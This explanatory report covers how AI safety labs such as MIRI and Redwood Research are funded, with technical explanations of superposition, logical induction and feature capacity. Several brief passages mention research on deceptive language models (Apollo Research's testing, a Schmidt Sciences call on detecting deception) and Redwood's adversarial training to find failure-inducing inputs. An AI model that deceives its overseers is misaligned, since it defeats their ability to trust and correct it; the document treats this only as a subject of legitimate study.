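# Charity-funded AI research labs: who pays, what they study, and what effective altruist donors change

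## How charity-funded AI labs are paid, and what they study

A charity-funded AI research lab is funded mainly by gifts and grants rather than sales or investment. Examples include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, all in Berkeley, California; Timaeus, a younger group that works on the mathematics of learning; and the much larger Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Many of these labs study alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, often using mathematical theory or experiments on very small neural networks. Donors close to the effective altruism movement have paid for much of that work. These labs have to go back to their donors every year or two, so what they can study depends partly on who controls the money and on what terms they give it.

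### The legal forms

In the United States, a nonprofit lab is usually a corporation exempt from tax under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which covers charitable, educational and scientific bodies. It may charge for its work, build up savings and pay good salaries, but it has no owners, and any surplus stays in the organisation under its board's control. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, and foundations can fund the lab with little paperwork. The lab cannot sell shares, so it cannot raise money against profits hoped for in ten years or offer its researchers part ownership, as an AI company can.

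A research group at a university has no legal existence of its own. The university receives the grant, employs the staff and keeps a share for buildings and administration. A professor's post normally survives a gap between grants, because the university pays for it, while a nonprofit lab in the same gap has only its savings. Some donors limit the university's share. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* sets the limit at 10 per cent of a project's direct costs, so that a grant of $110 may contain at most $10 for the university's general expenses. (Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety work; most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna.)

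New groups often have no charity status yet, but they can start work under a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that accepts grants for the group, holds the money, runs the payroll and takes legal responsibility for the group, usually for a percentage of its income. Sponsorship is common enough that the table in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) has a separate column for the charity that receives the money. Timaeus's grant that year went to Ashgro, and the grant for Apollo Research, a lab that tests AI models for deception, went to Rethink Priorities.

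### What a grant pays for

A lab may spend general support on anything within its mission, but it must spend a project grant on the work the grant specifies. The difference matters most for core team costs, the salaries and overheads of permanent staff, which continue whichever project is running. A lab's runway is the number of months it can operate on the money it already has.

Take an imaginary lab with six researchers. The amounts below are round figures chosen for easy arithmetic.

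| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Six salaries of $150,000 | $900,000 |
| Payroll taxes and benefits, at 20% of salaries | $180,000 |
| Computing time | $120,000 |
| Direct costs | $1,200,000 |
| Overheads, at 30% of direct costs | $360,000 |
| Total | $1,560,000 |

Overheads here cover the office, accounting, insurance, legal advice and the staff who run the lab. The lab spends $130,000 a month. If it has $1,040,000 in the bank, its runway is 1,040,000 ÷ 130,000 = 8 months.

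The overhead rate, 30 per cent, is the least certain number in the table. It is close to the flat 29 per cent that the MacArthur Foundation adopted for project grants in 2020. According to Funding for Real Change's *Synthesis report*, research had associated that rate with financially healthy organisations. It could be too low for a lab. Eckhart-Queenan, Etzel and colleagues (2019) report in *Momentum for Change* that nonprofit research labs among one large foundation's grantees had a median rate of 63 per cent. At that rate the imaginary lab would spend $163,000 a month and run out of money in a little over six months. Some of those labs presumably maintained expensive buildings and equipment, which an AI group that rents its computers does not need, so the true figure for AI labs may well be between 30 and 63 per cent.

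Suppose that a foundation funds one project, which takes up a third of the lab and has direct costs of $400,000. The foundation caps overheads at 15 per cent and adds $60,000, but a third of the lab's overheads is $120,000, so the lab is $60,000 short. Three such grants would keep all six researchers busy for a year and leave $180,000 unpaid, about six weeks of running costs. Caps like this were normal when Eckhart-Queenan and colleagues wrote. More than half of the 15 largest US foundations had a flat overhead rate of 15 per cent or less at the end of 2018, and project grants made up over three-quarters of US foundation giving. Of 274 nonprofits that those foundations funded together, more than half had run a deficit in at least two of the previous five years, and 40 per cent had less than three months of reserves.

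Whatever its overhead rate, a project grant ends with the project, and the researchers still need salaries while the director looks for the next grant. It also doesn't pay for the months someone spends trying an idea too vague to describe in an application. Funders like project grants because they can choose the work and check afterwards whether it was done. But general support is worth much more per dollar to a theory group, whose best result may be one that nobody planned.

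### Effective altruism and the main funders

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. It took shape around 2010 among philosophers at Oxford and charity evaluators in the United States, and its early causes included malaria nets and cash transfers to very poor households. Its members tend to compare causes by how much is at stake, how few people already work on them and how much extra money would help. By these criteria, reducing even a modest chance of catastrophe from advanced AI can rank above causes with far more visible victims, because the stakes are so large and so few people work on the problem. Critics say the probabilities in such comparisons are close to guesswork, but many EA donors accepted the argument and began giving to AI safety.

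Coefficient Giving mostly finds its grantees itself. Its *Grantmaking Process* describes how a staff investigator identifies a person or organisation, has a first conversation and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they agree, the investigator spends one to three months on the case, or four to six for complex and multi-year grants, and asks for about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Senior staff then take one or two weeks to decide on conditional approval. An outside partner, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, does the legal checks and pays the grant. More than 99.5 per cent of conditionally approved grants have gone through, so the selection happens before that stage, largely when an investigator chooses whom to call. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, the organisation told applicants that it expected to fund very few unsolicited proposals. It has since run some open calls,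 but staff still usually find the grantees.

A lab needs enough cash to last until a grant arrives. In 2024 the median US nonprofit waited 22 days for payment after approval, and the median US university waited 50. Including a three-month investigation, a lab needs more than four months from the first serious conversation to payment. A complex grant can take over seven months, so the imaginary lab with eight months of cash would have to start seeking one at once. After payment, Coefficient Giving requires no formal written reports by default, and an investigator typically checks in about every six months. Renewing a grant requires another investigation.

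The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) involves several people in its grant decisions. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supplies most of the money. The fund describes its method in *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*, where the S stands for "simulation". Outside recommenders read the applications and enter a curve for each one, estimating how much good an additional dollar would do at every level of funding. Tallinn enters similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much of his money he would entrust to each. A computer program calculates grants from these curves. The group then debates the results, people change their numbers, and the program runs again, with Tallinn making the final decision.

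The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed its grant process to favour applications that at least one recommender is excited about, whereas averaging recommenders' views would penalise applications that divide opinion. In 2024 it had twelve recommenders: six in a Main Track and three each in a Fairness Track and a Freedom Track. The Main Track recommended nothing for MIRI, but the Freedom Track recommended $54,000, and MIRI received that amount. An unusual theory group therefore has a better chance here than with a committee that looks for agreement, though the grant may be small. Every grant in the 2024 table was for general support, unlike the usual practice of large US foundations.

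The recommenders come from the same small field as the applicants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, among the people on the Main Track. Recommenders also work in a hurry. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, recalls that he worked well over the required hours as a recommender in two rounds and still had to rely on rules of thumb. He thinks constant fundraising does real damage because researchers start to choose work that a stranger can judge quickly, and he urges donors to make unconditional grants to people they trust. He has a personal interest in this advice, since he lives on such a grant, but he has also judged applications himself. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offers faster "speculation grants" for urgent needs, and applicants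 need one to be sure that the recommenders will consider their application.

Smaller sums also come from the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund. The Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, has mostly given between $5,000 and $200,000 to individuals and new projects. Such a grant can support one researcher for a year, but not a team of six. The fund's managers work part-time, and in April 2026 it announced that it was looking for new leaders. Manifund, which Austin Chen founded in 2023, gives budgets to individuals called regrantors, who choose the grants themselves. Regrantors don't need anyone else's agreement, so one well-informed regrantor can be enough to fund a group with no track record. The proposals and decisions are public, and the money can be sent within days.

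Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, chooses research topics and then invites proposals. Its calls specify subjects, grant sizes and deadlines, and most of its money goes to academics. TDAI's *Event Recap* (2026) told faculty at Ohio State University, where TDAI is the data institute, about several of these calls. One offered $300,000 to $1 million for methods that detect and steer deceptive behaviour in large language models, and another offered up to about $5 million for research on understanding and controlling risks from the most advanced systems. Ohio State researchers had already won awards of $500,000 and $92,364 from the foundation. Scientists outside the EA network can apply to such calls without an introduction, but they must fit their research to a subject the foundation has chosen. The number of funders is still growing,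 and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, recently joined them.

### Interpretability and the superposition model

A good share of this money has gone to interpretability, research that explains a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers in the network, called weights, until the outputs are good. Because nobody writes the network's rules by hand, nobody knows quite how it works. Ideally, each neuron, a unit inside the network, would respond to one feature, meaning a recognisable property of the input such as a curve in a picture or a mention of a particular person. In large language models that seems to be rare, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

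One way to find out why is to build a toy model, a network or mathematical system small or simple enough for researchers to understand fully. The best-known example in interpretability is *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by researchers at the company Anthropic. It examines whether a network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting the features overlap, which the paper calls superposition.

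Their network takes a list x of n numbers, one for each feature. A feature is absent (zero) with probability S, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. When S is close to 1, few features are active at once and the data are "sparse". The network multiplies x by a matrix W and gets a shorter list h = Wx with only m numbers, where m is less than n. It then tries to rebuild the original:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

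Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, b is a list of adjustable constants called biases, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Column Wᵢ of the matrix is the direction in which the network stores feature i. Training minimizes the total error Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)², where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i counts.

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension. The network could keep the first feature and drop the second, with W = [1, 0], or store both in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1]. The second option gives h = x₁ − x₂, and with zero biases the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only the first feature is active, at 0.8, the outputs are correct, at 0.8 and 0, because ReLU changes the false −0.8 in the second place to 0. The outputs are also correct if only the second feature is active. They are wrong if both are active.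 For example, inputs of 0.8 and 0.5 produce outputs of 0.3 and 0.

So the choice depends on how often the two features are active together. With equal importance and zero biases, the average error is (1 − S)/3 if the network drops one feature and (1 − S)²/3 if it stores both in opposite directions. At S = 0.9, superposition reduces the error from 0.033 to 0.0033. With dense data, the features are often active together, so the network does better if it stores only one and uses the bias to output the other's average value.

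Elhage and colleagues saw the same thing with five features of different importance in two dimensions. On dense data, the network stored only the two most important features, at right angles to each other. At 80 per cent sparsity, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon.

Without the ReLU none of this happens, and the algebra shows why. For a purely linear network the error behaves like the sum of two parts:

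Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)², where the second sum runs over all pairs i ≠ j

The left-hand part falls as the network represents more features. The right-hand part, interference, grows whenever two directions are not at right angles, whether their overlap is positive or negative, because the overlap is squared. A linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. With the ReLU, and with one feature active at full strength, the interference part becomes Σ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)². A negative overlap now adds nothing to the sum, and a slightly negative bias can cancel a small positive overlap, so the network has room for extra features.

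The team trained ten small networks at each of many combinations of sparsity and importance, and mapped whether an extra feature was ignored, overlapped with another or got a dimension to itself. The switch between these outcomes was abrupt, like a substance changing phase. A variant with a hidden layer learned to take absolute values, which showed that a network can compute with overlapping features as well as store them.

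The practical motive was safety. If researchers could list every feature in a network, they could begin to argue that it contains no machinery for, say, deliberate deception. Superposition makes such a list hard to compile, because features no longer correspond to individual neurons and nobody knows how many there are. One remedy the team proposed was to search a trained network for the overlapping directions. That work led to the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe the first one's activity as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) presents this progression from toy model to tool as an example for a later programme, *scale-aware* interpretability, to follow.

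### Why toy models suit small labs, and where they mislead

The networks above have between two and a few hundred inputs, and a researcher can train a small one on an ordinary computer. The work needs time and mathematical skill, so the money goes on salaries, which a lab on general support can pay without a partner who owns a data centre. Others can also check the results cheaply. Kshitij Sachan, then an intern at Redwood Research, repeated many of the experiments before publication, as did researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI. Sachan also found that the phase diagrams looked quite different when another activation function replaced ReLU.

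The 2022 model's other attraction is that researchers know the right answer in advance, because they invented the features. Nobody has a list of the features in a real language model. For this reason, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses the 2022 model to test its method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms, which should recover one mechanism for each column of W. Theorists have also studied the equation. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) makes all features equally important and distinguishes a state in which the network sacrifices some of them from one in which it represents them all. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) examines the conditions under which W and b represent any sparse input well.

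It is much less certain how much of this holds for large models. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition itself to carry over, and pointed out that real networks do contain the mixture of clean and muddled neurons that their model predicts. They were far less confident about the pentagons and other geometry, which they thought were at least partly a quirk of the set-up. Later work gives the main idea some support. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) examined open language models of up to 70 billion parameters and concluded that they are probably in strong superposition, without establishing why. However, Anthropic's own follow-up on a commercial model from 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), still calls the theory useful but not very thoroughly tested. A toy model can show that something is possible and explain how it would work, but it cannot show that a large network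 does the same thing, because the experiment assumes that features are independent and tidy.

Researchers can misread what even a toy model is doing. In 2025 Dan Braun and colleagues presented a network that seemed to compute 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, apparently a clean case of computation in superposition. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) found that the network had been learning noise, because its design accidentally mixed a little of every input into the target for every output. When they removed the mixing, the network did no better than one that computes 50 functions perfectly and ignores the rest. When they added random mixing instead, the advantage returned, and up to a point it grew with the amount of mixing. One of the investigators did this work while at Apollo Research. The experiments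 were cheap enough for a handful of people to run, which makes it easier for small groups to check each other's results as well as to publish mistaken ones.

Money becomes a constraint again when a lab moves from toy models to real ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a survey, lists superposition among the field's basic obstacles and notes that training sparse autoencoders for the most advanced models takes enormous computing power. The imaginary lab's $120,000 a year would pay for little of that. A lab of that size can work on smaller open models, find a partner with more computers, or stay with theory.

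## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute: theory paid for by individual donors

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. For years its staff mostly wrote and spoke about the dangers of machines more intelligent than people, and they co-hosted a conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and made mathematical research its main work. Its summer appeal in 2015, its largest until then, raised $631,957 from 263 donors, according to Soares (2015), then its executive director. That was about $2,400 per donor and roughly 40 per cent of the year's contributions. Some of the larger donors were close to the lab. Blake Borgeson had recently given $300,000 when MIRI (2016) described its growth plans, and he later joined the board.

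### Income, spending and savings

ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* collects the figures from MIRI's tax returns up to 2024. The rows for 2025 and 2026 are estimates that combine the forecasts in MIRI (2025) with the gifts listed in MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). The runway figures are slightly generous because they count all net assets, some of which a lab may not be able to turn into cash.

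| Year | Income ($ million) | Spending ($ million) | Net assets at year end ($ million) | Runway (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 8 |
| 2013 | 1.72 | 0.70 | 1.78 | 30 |
| 2015 | 1.66 | 1.65 | 2.26 | 16 |
| 2017 | 5.94 | 2.12 | 7.65 | 43 |
| 2020 | 7.84 | 7.72 | 9.56 | 15 |
| 2021 | 25.56 | 6.81 | 29.61 | 52 |
| 2022 | 1.91 | 5.33 | 23.76 | 54 |
| 2023 | 1.86 | 6.88 | 19.66 | 34 |
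| 2024 | 1.53 | 6.51 | 15.24 | 28 |
| 2025 | 3.4 (December appeal only) | 7.1 | 13.4 | 23 |
| 2026 | 12.9 (two gifts only) | 8.0 (budget) | 26.3 (before the year's spending) | 39 |

In 2021 MIRI received almost four times what it spent. Cryptocurrency prices were high that year, and MIRI says donors with cryptocurrency fortunes have given it substantial support in boom years. One of them was apparently Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) — Total Funding Raised* lists a gift from him in Ethereum's currency, although the site marks the whole entry as unverifiable.

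Over the next three years, MIRI took in $5.3 million and spent $18.7 million, using those savings to cover the difference. By 2024 gifts had fallen to $596,000, less than the $619,000 it earned in investment income.

MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) lists 28 employees for 2024 and $4.9 million in salaries and benefits, three-quarters of all spending. Pay had risen as the lab grew richer. Nate Soares earned $70,000 as executive director in 2016 and about $237,000 as president in 2024, while Yudkowsky's pay rose from about $122,000 to $600,000.

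### Logical induction

From 2013, MIRI's main programme was Agent Foundations, the study of how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions. Its researchers hoped that engineers could build reliable AI systems more easily by comparing them with a theoretical design that provably behaves well. Logical induction, a result from this programme that later brought MIRI a much larger grant, addresses a gap in probability theory.

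*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) addresses what a reasoner with limited computing time should believe about mathematical facts it has not yet worked out, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Unlike the result of an unseen coin toss, the digit follows from a definition, so anyone with enough computing time could work it out. Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about such facts. If statement A implies statement B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a perfectly consistent reasoner has to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

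"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a statement φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and its price on day n, written Pₙ(φ), represents the reasoner's probability for φ on that day. Meanwhile, a slow program searches for proofs and publishes a growing list of theorems, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ and so on. The aim is to price statements sensibly well before the program proves or refutes them.

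A trader is a rule that looks at the prices each day and places orders to buy and sell. It is efficiently computable if the time needed to work out its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Since many statements are still undecided on day n, the trader's cash and shares have no single value. Instead, they have a possible value under each assignment of "true" and "false" to statements that basic logic allows, given the theorems in Dₙ. The trader exploits the market if, over time, these possible values have a lower limit but no upper one, so the trader risks only a limited loss for unlimited gains. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

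The paper contains a small example. One day the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents and Goldbach's conjecture, a famous unproved claim about prime numbers, at 98 cents. A trader buys four shares in the first statement and sells three in the second and one in Goldbach's conjecture. The cost is

4 × $0.90 − 3 × $0.05 − 1 × $0.98 = $2.47

Once 1 + 1 = 2 is on the list of theorems, the four shares are worth $4 and the trader owes nothing on the three false ones. The trader's profit is 53 cents if Goldbach's conjecture is true, because the trader then owes $1 on it, and $1.53 if it is false. So the trader gains either way, before anyone has settled the conjecture. The criterion allows the market an occasional mistake like this. But if the market made one as bad every day, the trader's profit after n days would be at least 53n cents, which grows without limit.

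By the same reasoning, prices must follow even patterns that nobody has proved. Suppose a share in "the nth digit of π is a 7" always cost 30 cents. About one digit in ten seems to be a 7, so a trader could sell one share, wait until the digit was known, and then sell the next, for an average profit of 20 cents a share. Assuming there is no quick way to predict the digits, the price has to settle near 10 cents to prevent this.

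It is not obvious that such a market can exist, because prices and trades depend on each other. One difficult case is the statement "the price of this statement is below 50 cents". Traders should buy it at 40 cents, when it is true, and sell it at 60 cents, when it is false. If a trader switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore allow only strategies that vary continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between. Their algorithm combines the traders into one "supertrader", including more of them each day, and looks for prices that the supertrader cannot exploit. For statements like the one above, the price approaches 50 cents.

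"Logical Induction" lists twelve properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner of this kind. The algorithm is designed to have two of them: a computer can run it, and nobody can exploit it in practice. The paper proves that the other ten follow. For example, if a fast program produces an endless series of theorems, their prices approach $1 as fast as the program produces them, even if the proofs take far longer to find. Otherwise a trader could buy the theorems cheaply and wait for the proofs.

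This is a strong result about an old problem, but it is far from a usable system. The researchers called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power, it has no way to select the questions worth working on, and most of its guarantees concern the very long run, with poor limits on how long that takes. MIRI's own donors did not pay for all of the work. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version, acknowledges a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies.

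### Open Philanthropy's review and its grants

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. Its staff found the work unusually hard to judge and organised a review of five recent papers and results that MIRI considered among its best. Two of four technical advisers read each of the first four papers. The advisers were Jacob Steinhardt; Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center; and Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote outside reviews. Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, spent about 100 hours on MIRI's research agenda, and staff and advisers then met for a full day.

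Most reviewers found the papers technically non-trivial but unimpressive, except for one on computer-checked proofs. Open Philanthropy reported that its advisers considered the total output roughly what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI was studying was crucial for safety, and they agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. That last objection is stronger now that all the leading AI systems are based on deep learning.

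MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If that is right, the poor reviews are only weak evidence against the work, but donors must place a great deal of trust in a lab that outsiders cannot evaluate in 100 hours. The sample was also imperfect, because Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection weighted towards newer staff and only Dewey and Christiano reviewed the fifth item, logical induction. It was still unpublished and confidential, and they reviewed it after a presentation in person.

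Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It recognised that MIRI had worked on the subject when hardly anyone else did, thought MIRI's pessimistic outlook added variety to the field, and admitted that its own assessment might be wrong. It could have defended any figure between zero and $1.5 million a year, and chose the one it felt would best signal its attitude. MIRI publicly welcomed the grant as its largest to date and planned to double its research team again.

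A year later Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year and about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who cared about AI safety and whom the field regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with those qualifications who was as enthusiastic. The influence of this one review suggests that few people were able to judge the work. Open Philanthropy had also made other grants in the field by then, so a large one to MIRI no longer looked like a special endorsement. It was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, but it now thought that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

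The next grant, listed in Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*, was $150,000 in 2018 for programmers who wanted to switch to AI safety. In 2019 Open Philanthropy added $2.65 million of general support over two years, and in 2020 it gave $7.7 million. The annual rate had grown almost eightfold since 2016, but Open Philanthropy said with both grants that it saw the pros and cons much as before and that a committee's combined judgments had set the amount.

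MIRI (2020) expected the 2020 grant and what remained of the 2019 grant to cover about 60 per cent of its budget for two years. About $1.5 million of the 2020 grant was to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX, but Open Philanthropy ended its partnership with him and other funders took over his share. The five grants add up to $14.8 million, which matches Longterm Wiki's total for Open Philanthropy's support from 2016 to 2020, so the 2020 grant was probably the last.

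### From theory to policy and public communication

MIRI reconsidered its strategy in 2021 and 2022 and scaled back its plans for alignment research. In 2024 it announced a new strategy and began building two teams, one for communications and one for technical governance, which studies how governments could control AI development. It still supports a small amount of alignment research.

MIRI gives urgency as its reason for the move. AI companies are racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than any human, and MIRI believes that everyone will die if anyone succeeds with methods like today's. It therefore wants governments to agree to stop the race. On this view, mathematical research is useful only if there is time to finish it, and MIRI evidently no longer expected enough time. The move was also partly a return to the institute's work before 2013, although MIRI now describes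 its whole history up to about 2022 as mainly technical research.

The largest project of the new strategy was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Soares that reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. It cost MIRI far more than it earned. According to MIRI, several members of the US Congress said the book had influenced their thinking, while some journalists dismissed it. MIRI considers it too early to judge the book's effect. MIRI's governance team also drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence and studied how governments could monitor the computer chips needed to build it.

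MIRI tries to keep two years of spending in reserve. It said it dropped a fundraiser planned for 2024 because it still had slightly more than that. By late 2025 it expected to end the year with $10 million and to spend about $8 million in 2026, which left it $6 million short of its two-year target. It ran its first appeal in six years, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund promised to match the first $1.6 million. The 2026 budget reflects how far the lab had moved from theory, with $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research, which includes most of the governance work.

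About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, nearly a third of it on 31 December. With matching money, the appeal raised $3.4 million, 57 per cent of its target. MIRI suggested that a fall in cryptocurrency prices had reduced giving. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million, and shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. MIRI names Moskovitz himself, not Coefficient Giving, as the donor. MIRI says the appeal and these two gifts have roughly tripled its reserves.

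### What the savings and the small donors made possible

Small donors mattered most to MIRI in the years before it grew. In 2016 it expected to receive $1.6 million to $2 million from sources other than Open Philanthropy and to spend $1.8 million to $2 million, and it had more than a year's spending in the bank. Open Philanthropy's unfavourable review therefore affected how fast MIRI could grow, but not whether it survived. A lab that depended on Open Philanthropy alone would have had $500,000 for a programme costing almost four times as much, and would probably have had to lay off researchers in the same month that the paper on logical induction came out. The enthusiastic review that led to the 2017 grant might then have come too late to keep the team together.

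MIRI could not cover its costs at its present size with money from such donors alone. The $1.8 million from the 2025 appeal would pay for three months at that year's spending rate, and the two gifts of early 2026 were worth seven times as much. The money from 2021 gave MIRI its freedom between 2022 and 2024. MIRI could save most of what the other donors gave because Open Philanthropy was already paying more than half of its running costs.

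MIRI had enough in reserve to cover more than four years of spending, so it could change its purpose without asking for anyone's approval. Open Philanthropy might well have hesitated to approve the change. In 2016 its staff had complained that MIRI often communicated in an idiosyncratic and undiplomatic way, and thought this had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem. MIRI would have needed a good answer to that complaint to win support for a public campaign. Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, did give to MIRI in 2026, after the change. But by then he could judge a bestselling book, not just the idea he would have been funding in 2022.

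The savings also meant that for three years MIRI did not have to persuade anyone that it was spending the money well. Outsiders would have found that hard to check, because MIRI had for years kept its research private by default, for fear of speeding up the development of dangerous AI. People who gave in 2020 and 2021 to a lab known for mathematics ended up paying for a media campaign, and MIRI admitted in its 2025 appeal that it did not know how many past funders would support the new work. 155 earlier donors gave again, supplying 62 per cent of what individuals contributed.

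## Redwood Research: interpretability paid for by one large funder

Redwood Research opened in Berkeley in 2021 with nearly all its funding from one large donor, Open Philanthropy, instead of hundreds of small ones. Paul Christiano, who sat on its board and had proposed one of its first projects, and Jacob Steinhardt, who advised its researchers, had both reviewed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy in 2016. Buck Shlegeris, the chief technology officer, had worked at MIRI for two years. But Redwood wanted to run experiments on real language models, which MIRI's theoretical programme had largely left aside.

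### The grants

| Year | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $9.42 million | General support, in four grants |
| 2022 | $10.7 million | General support for 18 months |
| 2023 | $5.3 million | General support |
| 2025 | $1.1 million | Project grant for work with outside researchers |
| 2026 | More than $70 million | Two years of funding to expand the lab's work |

The first three rows follow Open Philanthropy's grant pages. Good Ventures' 2021 entry differs, listing two grants worth $8.79 million, perhaps because it predates the other two. The 2022 grant averages $7.1 million a year, almost as much as MIRI spent in its highest-spending years. The $1.1 million listed by Good Ventures came through Open Philanthropy's 2025 request for proposals, a public call listing the work it wanted to fund.

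The amount for 2026 is less clear. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's own *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives a higher figure, reporting that two grantmakers, Jake Mendel and Matt MacDermott, recently recommended more than $70 million over two years. The $36 million is about half of that, so it may be one year's share, or it may be a separate grant. Either way, Redwood now gets several times as much per year as it did in 2022.

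Few labs of Redwood's size have depended so heavily on one donor. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, a 2023 post by anonymous critics writing as Omega, found only one other notable source of income, $1.27 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy had therefore supplied about 94 per cent of Redwood's known funding. The FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had awarded Redwood another $6.6 million, but the money never arrived.

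About a third of the money went to Constellation, a large shared office that Redwood ran for its own staff and other safety groups. The rest paid for between six and fifteen researchers and related costs. Omega estimated that a junior or mid-level engineer earned $150,000 to $250,000, two to three times what universities paid but less than AI companies offered.

Redwood's first big project was adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that make a model fail and training it on them. Redwood wanted a language model that would never continue a story with someone being injured. In September 2022 its staff wrote that they "fell well short of that target", because they still found failures by sampling at random. Redwood's funding was for general support, so it could move staff to interpretability without applying for a new grant.

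### Capacity: dividing up a dimension

One of the first results took up the superposition model, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), by Adam Scherlis and colleagues, introduces a way to measure how much of a dimension each feature gets. (A polysemantic neuron is one that responds to several unrelated features.) If Wᵢ is again the direction of feature i, the capacity of that feature is

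Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all the features, including i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, because every other term in the sum is zero.

Two features of equal length that point in opposite directions along a single dimension, W₁ = 1 and W₂ = −1, each have a capacity of 1² / (1² + (−1)²) = 1/2. If the second is half as long, W₂ = −0.5, the capacities become 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8 and 0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.25) = 0.2. In the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found, with five features in two dimensions, each feature has a capacity of 2/5.

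In all these cases the capacities add up to the number of dimensions, and they can never add up to more. Training therefore divides a fixed total capacity among the features. Scherlis and colleagues show that features share a dimension only if a little extra capacity would reduce the error equally for each of them. Otherwise the network could reduce its error by moving capacity from one feature to another.

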